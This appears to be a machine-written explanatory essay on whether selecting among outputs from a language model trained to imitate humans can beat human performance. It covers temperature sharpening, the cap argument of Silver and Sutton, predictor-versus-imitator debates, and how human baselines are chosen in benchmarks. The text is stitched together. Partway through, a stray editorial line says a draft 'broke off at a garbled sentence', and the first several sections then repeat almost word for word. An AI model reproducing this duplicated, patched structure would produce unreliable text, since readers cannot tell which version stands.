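# Whether selection from a prior trained on human data can yield superhuman solutions

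## The argument that imitating humans limits a system to human performance

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict text that people wrote. Some researchers hold that such a model can at best match the people it learned from. Others point to cases in which a computer drew many answers from such a model, selected one by some rule, and ended up with a better answer than any contributor to the training data had given. The disagreement matters for forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and for safety, since some safety proposals depend on a system's outputs staying close to what a person might have done.

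### Prediction, sampling and temperature

During training, a language model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token the author actually wrote would get a higher probability in similar contexts. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, likens the task to autocomplete. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If half of the writers who reach a certain point continue with one word, 30% with another and 20% with a third, the ideal prediction is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

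A model's imitation prior is the distribution over outputs that it learns this way, before anyone selects among its outputs or trains it further on rewards. Its demonstrators are the people whose work is in the training data. The model generates text by drawing a token at random according to its probabilities, appending it to the passage and repeating. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

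Most systems also have a temperature setting, T, which changes the probabilities just before the draw. The computer raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the sum, so that the results add up to one again:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three complete answers to a question have the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.25 raises each to the fourth power, giving 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016. Dividing these by their sum, 0.0722, gives new probabilities of about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02, so the first answer now appears in nearly seven out of eight samples instead of half. The ranking of the answers stays the same at every temperature, so lowering the temperature helps only if the model's most probable answer is a good one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*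 (2024), a survey of open safety problems, cites a counting task on which OpenAI's GPT-4 did markedly worse when the correct answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100. When a wrong answer is the most probable because it is more common in text, a low temperature makes it more frequent.

### The cap argument

Suppose the three answers are diagnoses, and the doctors whose writing is in the training data give the right one half of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly will also be right half of the time, and it will make each mistake as often as they do. A bigger model or more data of the same kind won't help, because the mistakes are part of what the model is fitting. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for an idealised learner, showing that unmodified sampling from a perfect imitator cannot beat the best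 demonstrator on average. On this view, doing better requires another source of information about which answers are good.

Robotics researchers treat this limit as more or less settled. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) says that demonstrations are an upper bound for a robot that learns only by imitation, and that going past it requires a separate measure of performance, such as a reward. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a performance "ceiling" that remains "even with perfect imitation". *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same reasoning to training language models to use tools, such as a model that has to decide when thin search results justify another search. It argues that training examples can't cover every situation in which that decision comes up, and that even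 if they could, the model would only match the judgement of whoever produced them.

The best-known statement of the argument is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who played a central part in DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward signal). Silver and Sutton write that imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, but that "in isolation" it probably cannot reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. One reason they give is that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. Another is that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people already understand, so no existing text contains them. They add that an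 imitator learns the errors of its period along with the knowledge. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by running experiments and observing the results, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same.

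Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language that a computer can check. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, with the checker supplying the feedback. They say it was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This supports the claim that a second source of information can take a system beyond its human data. But AlphaProof also started from human proofs, which shows how much the qualification "in isolation" narrows their argument against imitation. A system that samples from an imitation prior and passes the samples to a proof checker isn't imitating in isolation either. Later in the same paper, they drop the qualification and say that systems centred on human data face a ceiling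 because "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The AlphaProof example doesn't establish this much stronger claim.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which focuses on reinforcement learning, because he thinks language models are fundamentally limited by their reliance on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The company was valued at $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver said that supplying knowledge people already have does not settle how an AI "can learn for itself to solve problems".

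### Predictors and imitators

Some critics reject the premise that a language model's training task is to copy people. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, points out that predicting a text can be far harder than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right meets the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to manage this for large primes, but he uses the example to show that the training task isn't limited by the writer's ability. Similarly, a scientist writing a results section reports what happened in the laboratory, while the model has to predict how the experiment came out. Someone who can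 foresee exactly which errors you will make also knows more than you do, and could act your part, errors included, without being as error-prone as you are.

An experiment gives some support to the example of the results section. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) describes BrainBench, a test of telling a neuroscience paper's real abstract from a version with altered results. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% and human experts averaged 63.4%. The models picked the version whose text was less surprising to them, which is close to the task they were trained on. So a predictor can outperform experts in the field whose papers it learned from. But picking the likelier of two finished abstracts is very different from writing a better paper, and the argument that imitation caps performance is about what a model produces.

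Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a related objection in a reply to Yudkowsky. He agreed that a GPT is best thought of as a predictor and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human, but he argued that the loss function, the penalty that training minimises, doesn't determine where the model's useful thinking comes from. A model might develop its own clever thinking because that helps it predict what people say, or it might get its cleverness from the predictions themselves, by copying useful steps of human reasoning that lead to correct conclusions in the model for the same reason they do in people. Christiano proposed asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, then asking it to predict a person reasoning step by step about that outcome. If the imitated reasoning does better, a significant part of the model's ability depends on imitation.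 He expected each method to do better in some respects, and expected AI to transform the world well before models got near the limit that Yudkowsky described.

He also doubted that you can learn much about a learner from the difficulty of its task. Suppose you play rock, paper, scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than most of mathematics, but a player who wins a third of the time has done nothing impressive. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the same thread, arguing that models and brains both have limited resources for prediction. The most efficient way to predict a person's systematic error is often to run the process that leads to it, and random errors are hardly worth predicting. If that is right, real models will have learned a good deal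 of human error by re-enacting it.

When *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that "GPT" can mean two things, and proposed the word "simulator" for one of them, the trained model that people sample from. This distinction seems to capture the difficulty, since training may push a model to know more than any writer did, while sampling from it may still return the kind of text those writers would have produced.

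That draft broke off at a garbled sentence, so here is the complete section.

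## The argument that imitating humans limits a system to human performance

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict text that people wrote. Researchers disagree about whether such a model can outperform the people it learned from. Some argue that a system that imitates people can at best equal them. Others point to cases in which a computer drew many answers from such a model, selected one by some rule, and got a better answer than any contributor to the training data had given. The question matters for forecasts of AI capabilities and for safety, since some safety proposals depend on a system's outputs staying close to what a person might have done.

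### Prediction, sampling and temperature

During training, a language model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token the author actually wrote would get a higher probability in similar contexts. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) likens predicting the next token to autocomplete. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If half of the writers who reach a certain point continue with one word, 30% with another and 20% with a third, the ideal probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

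A model's imitation prior is the distribution over outputs that it learns this way, before anyone selects among its outputs or trains it further on rewards. Its demonstrators are the people whose work is in the training data. The model generates text by drawing a token at random according to its probabilities, appending it to the passage and repeating. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

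Most systems also have a temperature setting, T, which changes the probabilities just before the draw. The computer raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the sum, so that the results add up to one again:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 now belong to three one-word answers to a question, and the temperature is 0.25. The exponent is then 4, and the fourth powers are 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0722, gives new probabilities of about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The ranking of the answers stays the same at every temperature, so a low setting helps only if the most probable answer is a good one, and sometimes it isn't. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open safety problems, cites a counting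 task on which OpenAI's GPT-4 did markedly worse when the correct answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100. When a wrong answer is the most probable because it is common in text, a low temperature makes it more frequent.

### The cap argument

Suppose a model is trained on the writing of doctors who give the right diagnosis half of the time. If it imitates them perfectly, it will also be right half of the time, and it will make each mistake as often as they do. A bigger model or more data of the same kind won't help, because the mistakes are part of what the model is fitting. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that an idealised learner that imitates its demonstrators perfectly cannot beat the best of them on average when its outputs are sampled without modification. On this view, doing better requires some other source of information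 about which answers are good.

Robotics researchers often state this limit as fact. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) says that demonstrations set an upper bound on the performance of a robot that learns only by imitation, and that exceeding it requires a separate measure of performance, such as a reward. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes a performance "ceiling" that remains "even with perfect imitation". The same reasoning now appears in advice on training language models to use tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that examples can't cover every situation in which a model has to decide whether thin search results justify another search, and that even if they could, the model would only match the judgement of whoever produced them.

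*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is a prominent statement of the argument. David Silver played a central part in DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward signal). They write that imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, but that "in isolation" it probably cannot reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They give several reasons. Developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. New theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people already understand, so no existing text contains them. A system that imitates people also learns their era's errors along with its knowledge. One trained on human reasoning from 5,000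 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by running experiments and observing the results, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same.

One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a computer-checkable formal language. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, with feedback from the checker. They say it was the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This supports the claim that a second source of information can take a system beyond its human data. But Silver and Sutton concede a lot with the words "in isolation", since AlphaProof started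 from human proofs too. A system that samples from an imitation prior and passes the samples to a proof checker isn't imitating in isolation either. Later in the same paper, they drop the qualification and claim that human-centred methods impose a ceiling because "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The AlphaProof example doesn't establish this much stronger claim.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which is pursuing reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he left because he regards language models as fundamentally limited by their basis in human knowledge. In a talk covered by Physics World, he said that supplying an AI with knowledge people already have leaves open how it "can learn for itself to solve problems". Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*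 (2026) reports that the company was valued at $5 billion by September 2026.

### Predictors and imitators

Some critics reject the premise that a language model's training task is to copy people. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, points out that predicting a text can be far harder than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply primes, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to manage this for large primes, but he uses the example to argue that the writer's ability doesn't limit how much ability the training task can require. Similarly, a scientist writing the results section of a paper reports what happened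 in the laboratory, while the model has to guess how the experiment came out. Someone who can foresee exactly which errors you will make could also imitate you, errors included, without being as error-prone as you are.

The example of the results section has some experimental support. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) describes BrainBench, a test of telling the real abstract of a neuroscience paper from a version with altered results. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% and human experts 63.4%. The experimenters counted the version to which a model assigned higher probability as its choice, a measure close to what training rewards. So a predictor can outperform experts in the field whose papers it learned from. But picking the likelier of two finished abstracts is very different from writing a better paper, and the cap argument concerns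 what a model produces.

In a reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a GPT is a predictor and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human. But he argued that the loss function, the penalty that training minimises, doesn't determine where the model's useful thinking comes from. A model might think well in order to predict what people say, or it might think well because predicting what people say has taught it to copy useful steps of human reasoning. Those steps lead to correct conclusions in the model for the same reason that they do in people. Christiano proposed comparing a model's direct prediction of the outcome of a news story with the answer it reaches by predicting a person reasoning step by step about that outcome. To the extent that the imitated reasoning does better, the model's ability depends on imitation. He thought that each method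 was smarter in some ways, and he expected AI to transform the world well before models got near the limit.

He also doubted that we can infer much about a learner from the difficulty of its task. Suppose you play rock, paper, scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a player who wins a third of the time has done nothing impressive. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the same thread: models and brains both have limited resources for prediction. The simplest way to predict a person's systematic error is often to run the process that produced it, and random errors are hardly worth the effort of predicting. If that is right, real models will have learned a good deal of human error by re-enacting it.

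Training may thus lead a model to learn more than any one writer knew, while sampling from it still produces the kind of text those writers would have written. The economist Tom Cunningham gives a hypothetical case in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023). Suppose a model has learned from astronomical records a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it would answer as the astronomers would, but if given the opening words of an observation made on that date, it would fill in the true position. Cunningham knew of no clear-cut real example.

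Two commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued over the same problem in chess. The commenter titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained on every human game but no computer games. He argued that it would model the psychology of Magnus Carlsen and be crushed by Stockfish, a program built to win. Tom Shlomi answered that some records name the winner before listing the moves, so a good enough predictor could produce superhuman play for White if its prompt began with a White win. Titotal considered this still pattern matching on human games. Neither offered an experiment, but chess is well suited to one because results against a calibrated opponent measure strength without relying on anyone's opinion of the moves.

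Bowman gave two reasons why human performance is not an upper bound for language models. They learn from far more text than any person reads, which gives them more to memorise and perhaps to combine. Developers also often train them further by reinforcement learning, which teaches them to produce answers that people find helpful without anyone having to demonstrate such answers. The first reason counts against a cap on imitation, at least when a model is compared with a single person, because a model that answers like a hydrologist about water and like an entomologist about insects has a range that no individual has. The second reason does not refute the argument for a cap, because it relies on a further source of information to help models get past their demonstrators, as Silver and Sutton also do.

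### Three claims about the cap

The claim that imitation limits a model to human level can mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

The mildest claim is that samples from an imitation prior are, on average, no better than the demonstrators' work. For unmodified sampling from a perfect imitator, this follows from the arithmetic of the doctors' example, as long as the comparison is with the best demonstrator. Testing the claim in practice requires knowing how good the demonstrators were and scoring the model's outputs on the same scale.

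A much stronger claim is that the model cannot produce anything outside the human range. Superhuman outputs would then lie outside the model's support, the set of outputs with a probability above zero. This is false for ordinary language models, because their final step, the softmax function, gives every token at least a tiny probability. A defender might reply that the probability is too small to matter, but that is a weaker claim than saying it is zero.

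This last claim is that the distribution contains better-than-human outputs, but they are too rare to find. Whether that is true depends on how rare they are. If a good answer has a probability of one in a thousand, a computer needs about a thousand draws on average to produce it, which takes little computing. But if a proof needs a hundred unusual steps in a row and the model takes each with probability one half, the chance of the whole proof is about 10⁻³⁰, which is too small for plain sampling to find it in practice. Someone also has to recognise the good answer among the bad ones. A single superhuman output refutes the stronger claim that the distribution contains none, but it refutes the claim about rarity only if the search that found it was practical.

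### Three ways of getting more out of a prior

The methods that might exceed the human limit differ in where their information comes from. Sharpening uses no outside judge and concentrates the output on answers to which the model already assigns high probability, for example by lowering the temperature or taking the most frequent answer among many samples. In the doctors' example, if the right diagnosis has probability 0.5, a temperature of 0.25 raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 87%. This somewhat weakens the argument for a limit, since the improvement came without any information about which answer was right. But if the right diagnosis is the one with probability 0.3, the same temperature cuts its share to 11%.

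Selection with an evaluator means drawing several outputs from a model, without changing its weights, and keeping the one that scores best on a check such as a test suite, a proof checker or a game simulator. If the model gives the right diagnosis with probability 0.3, ten independent draws will include it with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and a reliable test can then confirm it. The evaluator adds information that the prior lacked, but its errors also affect which output is kept.

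Reward training is reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights to make highly scored outputs more likely. After enough of it, the model might give the diagnosis that started at 0.3 on nearly every first try, and it would no longer be sampling from its imitation prior. Silver and Sutton warn that if the reward comes from human raters, the system is limited again, because it can't discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. That limit may still be higher than the one from imitation, since people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. Cunningham cites an experiment in which developers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the human writers may have been aiming at something other than what the raters rewarded.

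Leading systems of 2026 combine these operations, so their scores don't show what sharpening or selection would achieve with an untouched imitation prior. An earlier reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek also combined them. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers began with thousands of examples of human-style reasoning and applied reward training. They then sampled from the result, trained the model to imitate a selection of the outputs, and finished with a second round of reward training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the finished model, cautions that the model's human-like reasoning patterns may owe a lot to the curation of the examples. The experimenters also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which added some sharpening. To measure the effect of sharpening or selection alone, an experiment must freeze the weights after imitation and vary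 only how outputs are drawn and chosen.

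## Which human performance counts as the baseline

A claim that a system "beat humans" can mean that it beat a typical person, a committee or the best performer on each item, and the same scores may support one of these claims and refute another. Cunningham defines four comparisons for questions with numerical answers. Let a be the correct answer to a question, c the computer's answer and hᵢ the answer of person i in a group of m people. E[ ] is the average over all questions. The computer passes a comparison if its error, E[(a − c)²], is no larger than the human error in the table.

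| Baseline | Cunningham's name | Human error |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | weak | (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Averaged answer | medium | E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] |
| Best person | strong | minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Best answer to each question | super-strong | E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] |

We choose the best person once, after looking at the whole test, but we choose the person with the best answer separately for each question.

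The average of several people's guesses can be better or worse than the best individual guess, as Cunningham notes. Suppose two people guess the length of a 100 km river. If they guess 90 and 110 km, each has a squared error of 100, but their average is exactly right. If they guess 100 and 130 km, the first person is exactly right and the average is off by 15 km. The squared error of the average is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors, because the difference between the two is the variance of the guesses, which can't be negative.

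The guesses of 90 and 110 also show that "super-strong" is a slightly misleading name. Both are off by 10, so a computer could match the best individual guess and still do worse than the average of the two. A majority vote on right-or-wrong questions can't beat the best individual answer in this way, because the winning answer is always one that somebody gave.

Cunningham thinks imitation can easily pass the first three comparisons by removing noise and combining people's specialities. He argues that a model could pass the fourth only by combining what different people know to infer something, starting from better assumptions than theirs, or using knowledge they have but can't put into words.

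### An example with ten questions

Three experts take a ten-question test. Expert A misses questions 1, 2 and 10, B misses 3, 4 and 10, and C misses 5, 6 and 10. Each scores 7, so the average and best individual scores are both 7. The majority vote scores 9, because two experts outvote the one who is wrong on each of the first six questions, and all three answer questions 7, 8 and 9 correctly. Taking the best answer to each question also gives 9, because all three missed question 10.

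A system that scores 9 has outscored every expert, but at least one expert may have got each of those 9 questions right. To go beyond the group, a system has to answer question 10, which no expert got right. The total score doesn't always reveal this, since a system that gets question 10 right and misses three others scores 7, the same as each expert. If the test is multiple choice with four options, a blind guess at question 10 is right a quarter of the time, so a convincing demonstration needs many questions that no expert got right.

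The vote scores lower than the best answer to each question when experts share mistakes. If B had missed question 1 instead of question 3 and given the same wrong answer as A, the vote would have scored 8, but the best answer to each question would still have scored 9.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares teams of people with OpenAI's o4-mini on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research institute maintains. In 2025, Epoch AI brought about forty strong mathematicians and students to MIT, put them into eight teams and gave them 4.5 hours for 23 of the problems. The average team solved 19%, and the better teams solved 26%. o4-mini solved five problems, or 22%, which put it less than one problem ahead of the average team and behind the better ones. Together, the teams solved 35% of the problems, including all five that o4-mini solved.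 These scores are long out of date as a measure of AI. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks.

### Published records and equal conditions

For research problems, another baseline is the best published result, such as the best known construction in a branch of mathematics. It draws on everyone who has published on the problem, which can be a far larger group than any experimenter could recruit. But how hard it is to beat depends on how hard those people tried. A new record is much stronger evidence of superhuman ability if mathematicians have worked on the problem for fifty years than if two people spent an afternoon on it.

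The other baseline is people who have the same time, tools and number of attempts as the system. In the FrontierMath competition, the human score of 35% was based on eight tries at each problem, while the model had only one. Epoch AI thought this score was too generous to the humans. It thought the average team score was too harsh, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. Extra attempts also help models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 29% of a larger set of the problems with one attempt each and 43% with eight. In the competition, o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one.

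A hiring test at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave opposite results at different time limits. Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, describes a programming task that more than 1,000 applicants had completed. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within two hours, but the best human submission without a time limit was still well ahead of anything Claude had achieved. Neither side of the two-hour comparison worked alone. The human had made heavy use of an earlier Claude model, and Claude had given up on improving its program until Hume told it what speed was possible. (In a separate automated trial, it also beat the two-hour human results.)

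*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) matched conditions more closely. In each of its eight AI research tasks, a person or a model designs experiments and a fixed coding agent runs them. Everyone had 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor and 120 hours overall. At least two experts attempted each task without AI assistance in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the baseline. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing than this baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did, even though both had the same limits on computing and time. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the multiplier depends on the skill of the people they recruited. With 24 experts across eight tasks, each baseline is the best of only a few attempts.

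### When people write the answer key

Suppose the organisers of the ten-question test don't know the answers and use the experts' majority vote as the key. If all three experts gave the same wrong answer to question 10, the key is wrong on that question. A system that answers all ten questions correctly then scores 9, while one that answers the first nine correctly and repeats the experts' mistake scores 10. The test therefore can't show that a system is more accurate than the experts' majority vote.

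Many language benchmarks have answer keys of this kind. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) explains how researchers measured human performance on SQuAD1.1, a reading comprehension test. They collected at least three human answers to each question, then scored one against the others. The human score therefore measured agreement between people, and the best systems later exceeded it by 8.3 percentage points. A system can do this by giving the usual answer more consistently than any one person does.

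For some tasks, human judgment is the only standard. Cunningham argues that a sentence means roughly what the average reader takes it to mean, so a computer can't understand it better than everyone. But whether a photograph shows a dog is a fact about the world, and the people who labelled it may be wrong. He suggests taking new photographs of known objects, or blurring old ones, so that the tester knows the right answer regardless of what anyone sees in the picture. Chess ratings don't depend on human labels, and neither did the answer key for the neuroscience test in the previous section, which came from laboratory results.

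Errors in the answer key matter most when systems score near the top of a test. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a later relabelling by people. By that standard, 11.1% of all labels in the validation set were wrong, but the figure was 61% among images that all 66 classifiers in one group were marked as getting wrong. So when every system fails an item, the error is more likely to be in the key, at least on ImageNet. The relabelling is also human judgment, and for 14% of the images, a second relabelling disagreed with it about whether the original label was right.

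Researchers have tried to correct for errors by human graders. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the score r that a system with true accuracy θ will receive:

r = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Graders accept a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. If the true accuracy θ is 0.95, s is 0.9 and f is 0.2, the measured score r is only 0.865. The true accuracy can be recovered from s and f as (r − f)/(s − f). But estimating s and f requires some answers already known to be correct or wrong, which are hard to get for questions that no expert can answer. Graders who accept 90% of ordinary correct answers might also reject most correct answers that contradict their beliefs. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) assumes that nobody can observe the true labels, and argues that claiming superhuman performance requires estimating the humans' accuracy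 as well as the machine's. On that basis, it reports that some models had already passed people at classifying sentiment and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

People can sometimes help test answers that none of them could supply. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), each specialist only has to say whether an option from their own field is correct, and a "no" rules that option out. Suppose there are four options and the specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the system will then match the excluded option a third of the time. If 5% of its answers match, about 15% are wrong, even though nobody has identified the right answers. The estimate depends on the exclusions being random, and real specialists may find some wrong options much easier to reject than others.

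### The best person in a sample

Even with a reliable key, the best person who took a test is unlikely to be the best in the world. If we choose 100 people at random, the probability that they include anyone from the top one in a thousand is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or just under 10%. With 1,000 people it is still only 63%. But the top scorer on a short test has probably been lucky, in which case their score overstates their ability.

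In the Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer percentiles of human performance to the maximum. They would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report the share that a system outperforms. They note that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify, and that even a representative sample is unlikely to cover the full range of human ability. Percentiles are sensible for measuring general ability, but they don't show whether a model has surpassed its demonstrators, because a model trained on specialists' work could outperform 99% of adults and still be worse than every specialist it learned from.

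Developers of older benchmarks often took little care in choosing whom they tested. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the best systems beat the human baseline on six. But Declerck and colleagues found that on one task people had answered only 3% of the test questions, while systems answered all of them. Workers on another task earned $3.60 an hour. Most of the human scores were majority votes, but one was an average of individual scores, so they mixed two of Cunningham's baselines.

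*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, would make such problems easier to spot. Developers following it should state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, and how they were recruited. They should also report any differences between the human test and the AI test, and justify any difference in how they summarise the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps.

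### Persuasion against a declared set of experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes its human baselines in unusual detail. People rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift for each group of human persuaders, compared with the shift among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

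| Persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; a week's notice | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better in major competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
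| Coached debaters | 43 | The same debaters after about 8 hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |

The AI systems beat every group, including random laypeople by 8.2 points and coached debaters by 4.1. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two studies, pulling the noisy individual results towards the group average so that a lucky run wouldn't look like talent. The highest of the 318 estimates was 4 points below the AI average. This is good evidence that the systems beat the best person in the sample, but the researchers say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Persuaders and listeners were also strangers, so people whose audience already trusts them might do better.

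The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The result without these limits is the relevant one for a political campaign choosing between debaters and software, but the tie seems more informative about whether the AI argues better than a skilled person, message for message.

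We can't tell from the study how persuasive an imitation prior is, because it tested finished commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose training included rewards as well as imitation. The researchers also told the models to use the strategy that had been most effective at changing attitudes in earlier experiments.

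## Why a vote among imperfect demonstrators can beat each of them

Zhang and colleagues isolate the effect of imitation with a mathematical model that leaves out reward training. They work out when a learner that sees only what its demonstrators did can outscore all of them.

### The setting and the definition of transcendence

Suppose there are k demonstrators. When demonstrator i faces an input x, such as a chess position, they give the output y, such as a move, with probability fᵢ(y|x). For each input in the training data, one demonstrator, picked at random with equal chances, supplies the output. The frequencies in the data are then the average of the demonstrators' probabilities, which statisticians call a mixture:

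f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

A reward r(x, y) measures how good each output is. The learner never sees it, but we can use it to score the learner and the demonstrators on the same scale. If f is any rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, its average reward is

R(f) = Eₓ[Σ_y f(y|x) r(x, y)]

where Eₓ is the average over test inputs. Writing f̂ for the trained model, transcendence means that

R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

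The comparison is with the single best demonstrator over the whole test, which is Cunningham's "strong" baseline.

### Why plain sampling earns only the average

Proposition 1 says that a perfect imitator can't transcend if we sample from it without changing its probabilities. The proof has three steps. With unlimited data and no limit on what the learner can represent, training makes the model's probabilities equal to the frequencies in the data, so f̂ = f̄. The average reward is a weighted sum of probabilities, so averaging several demonstrators' probabilities also averages their rewards. And an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. In symbols:

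R(f̂) = R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

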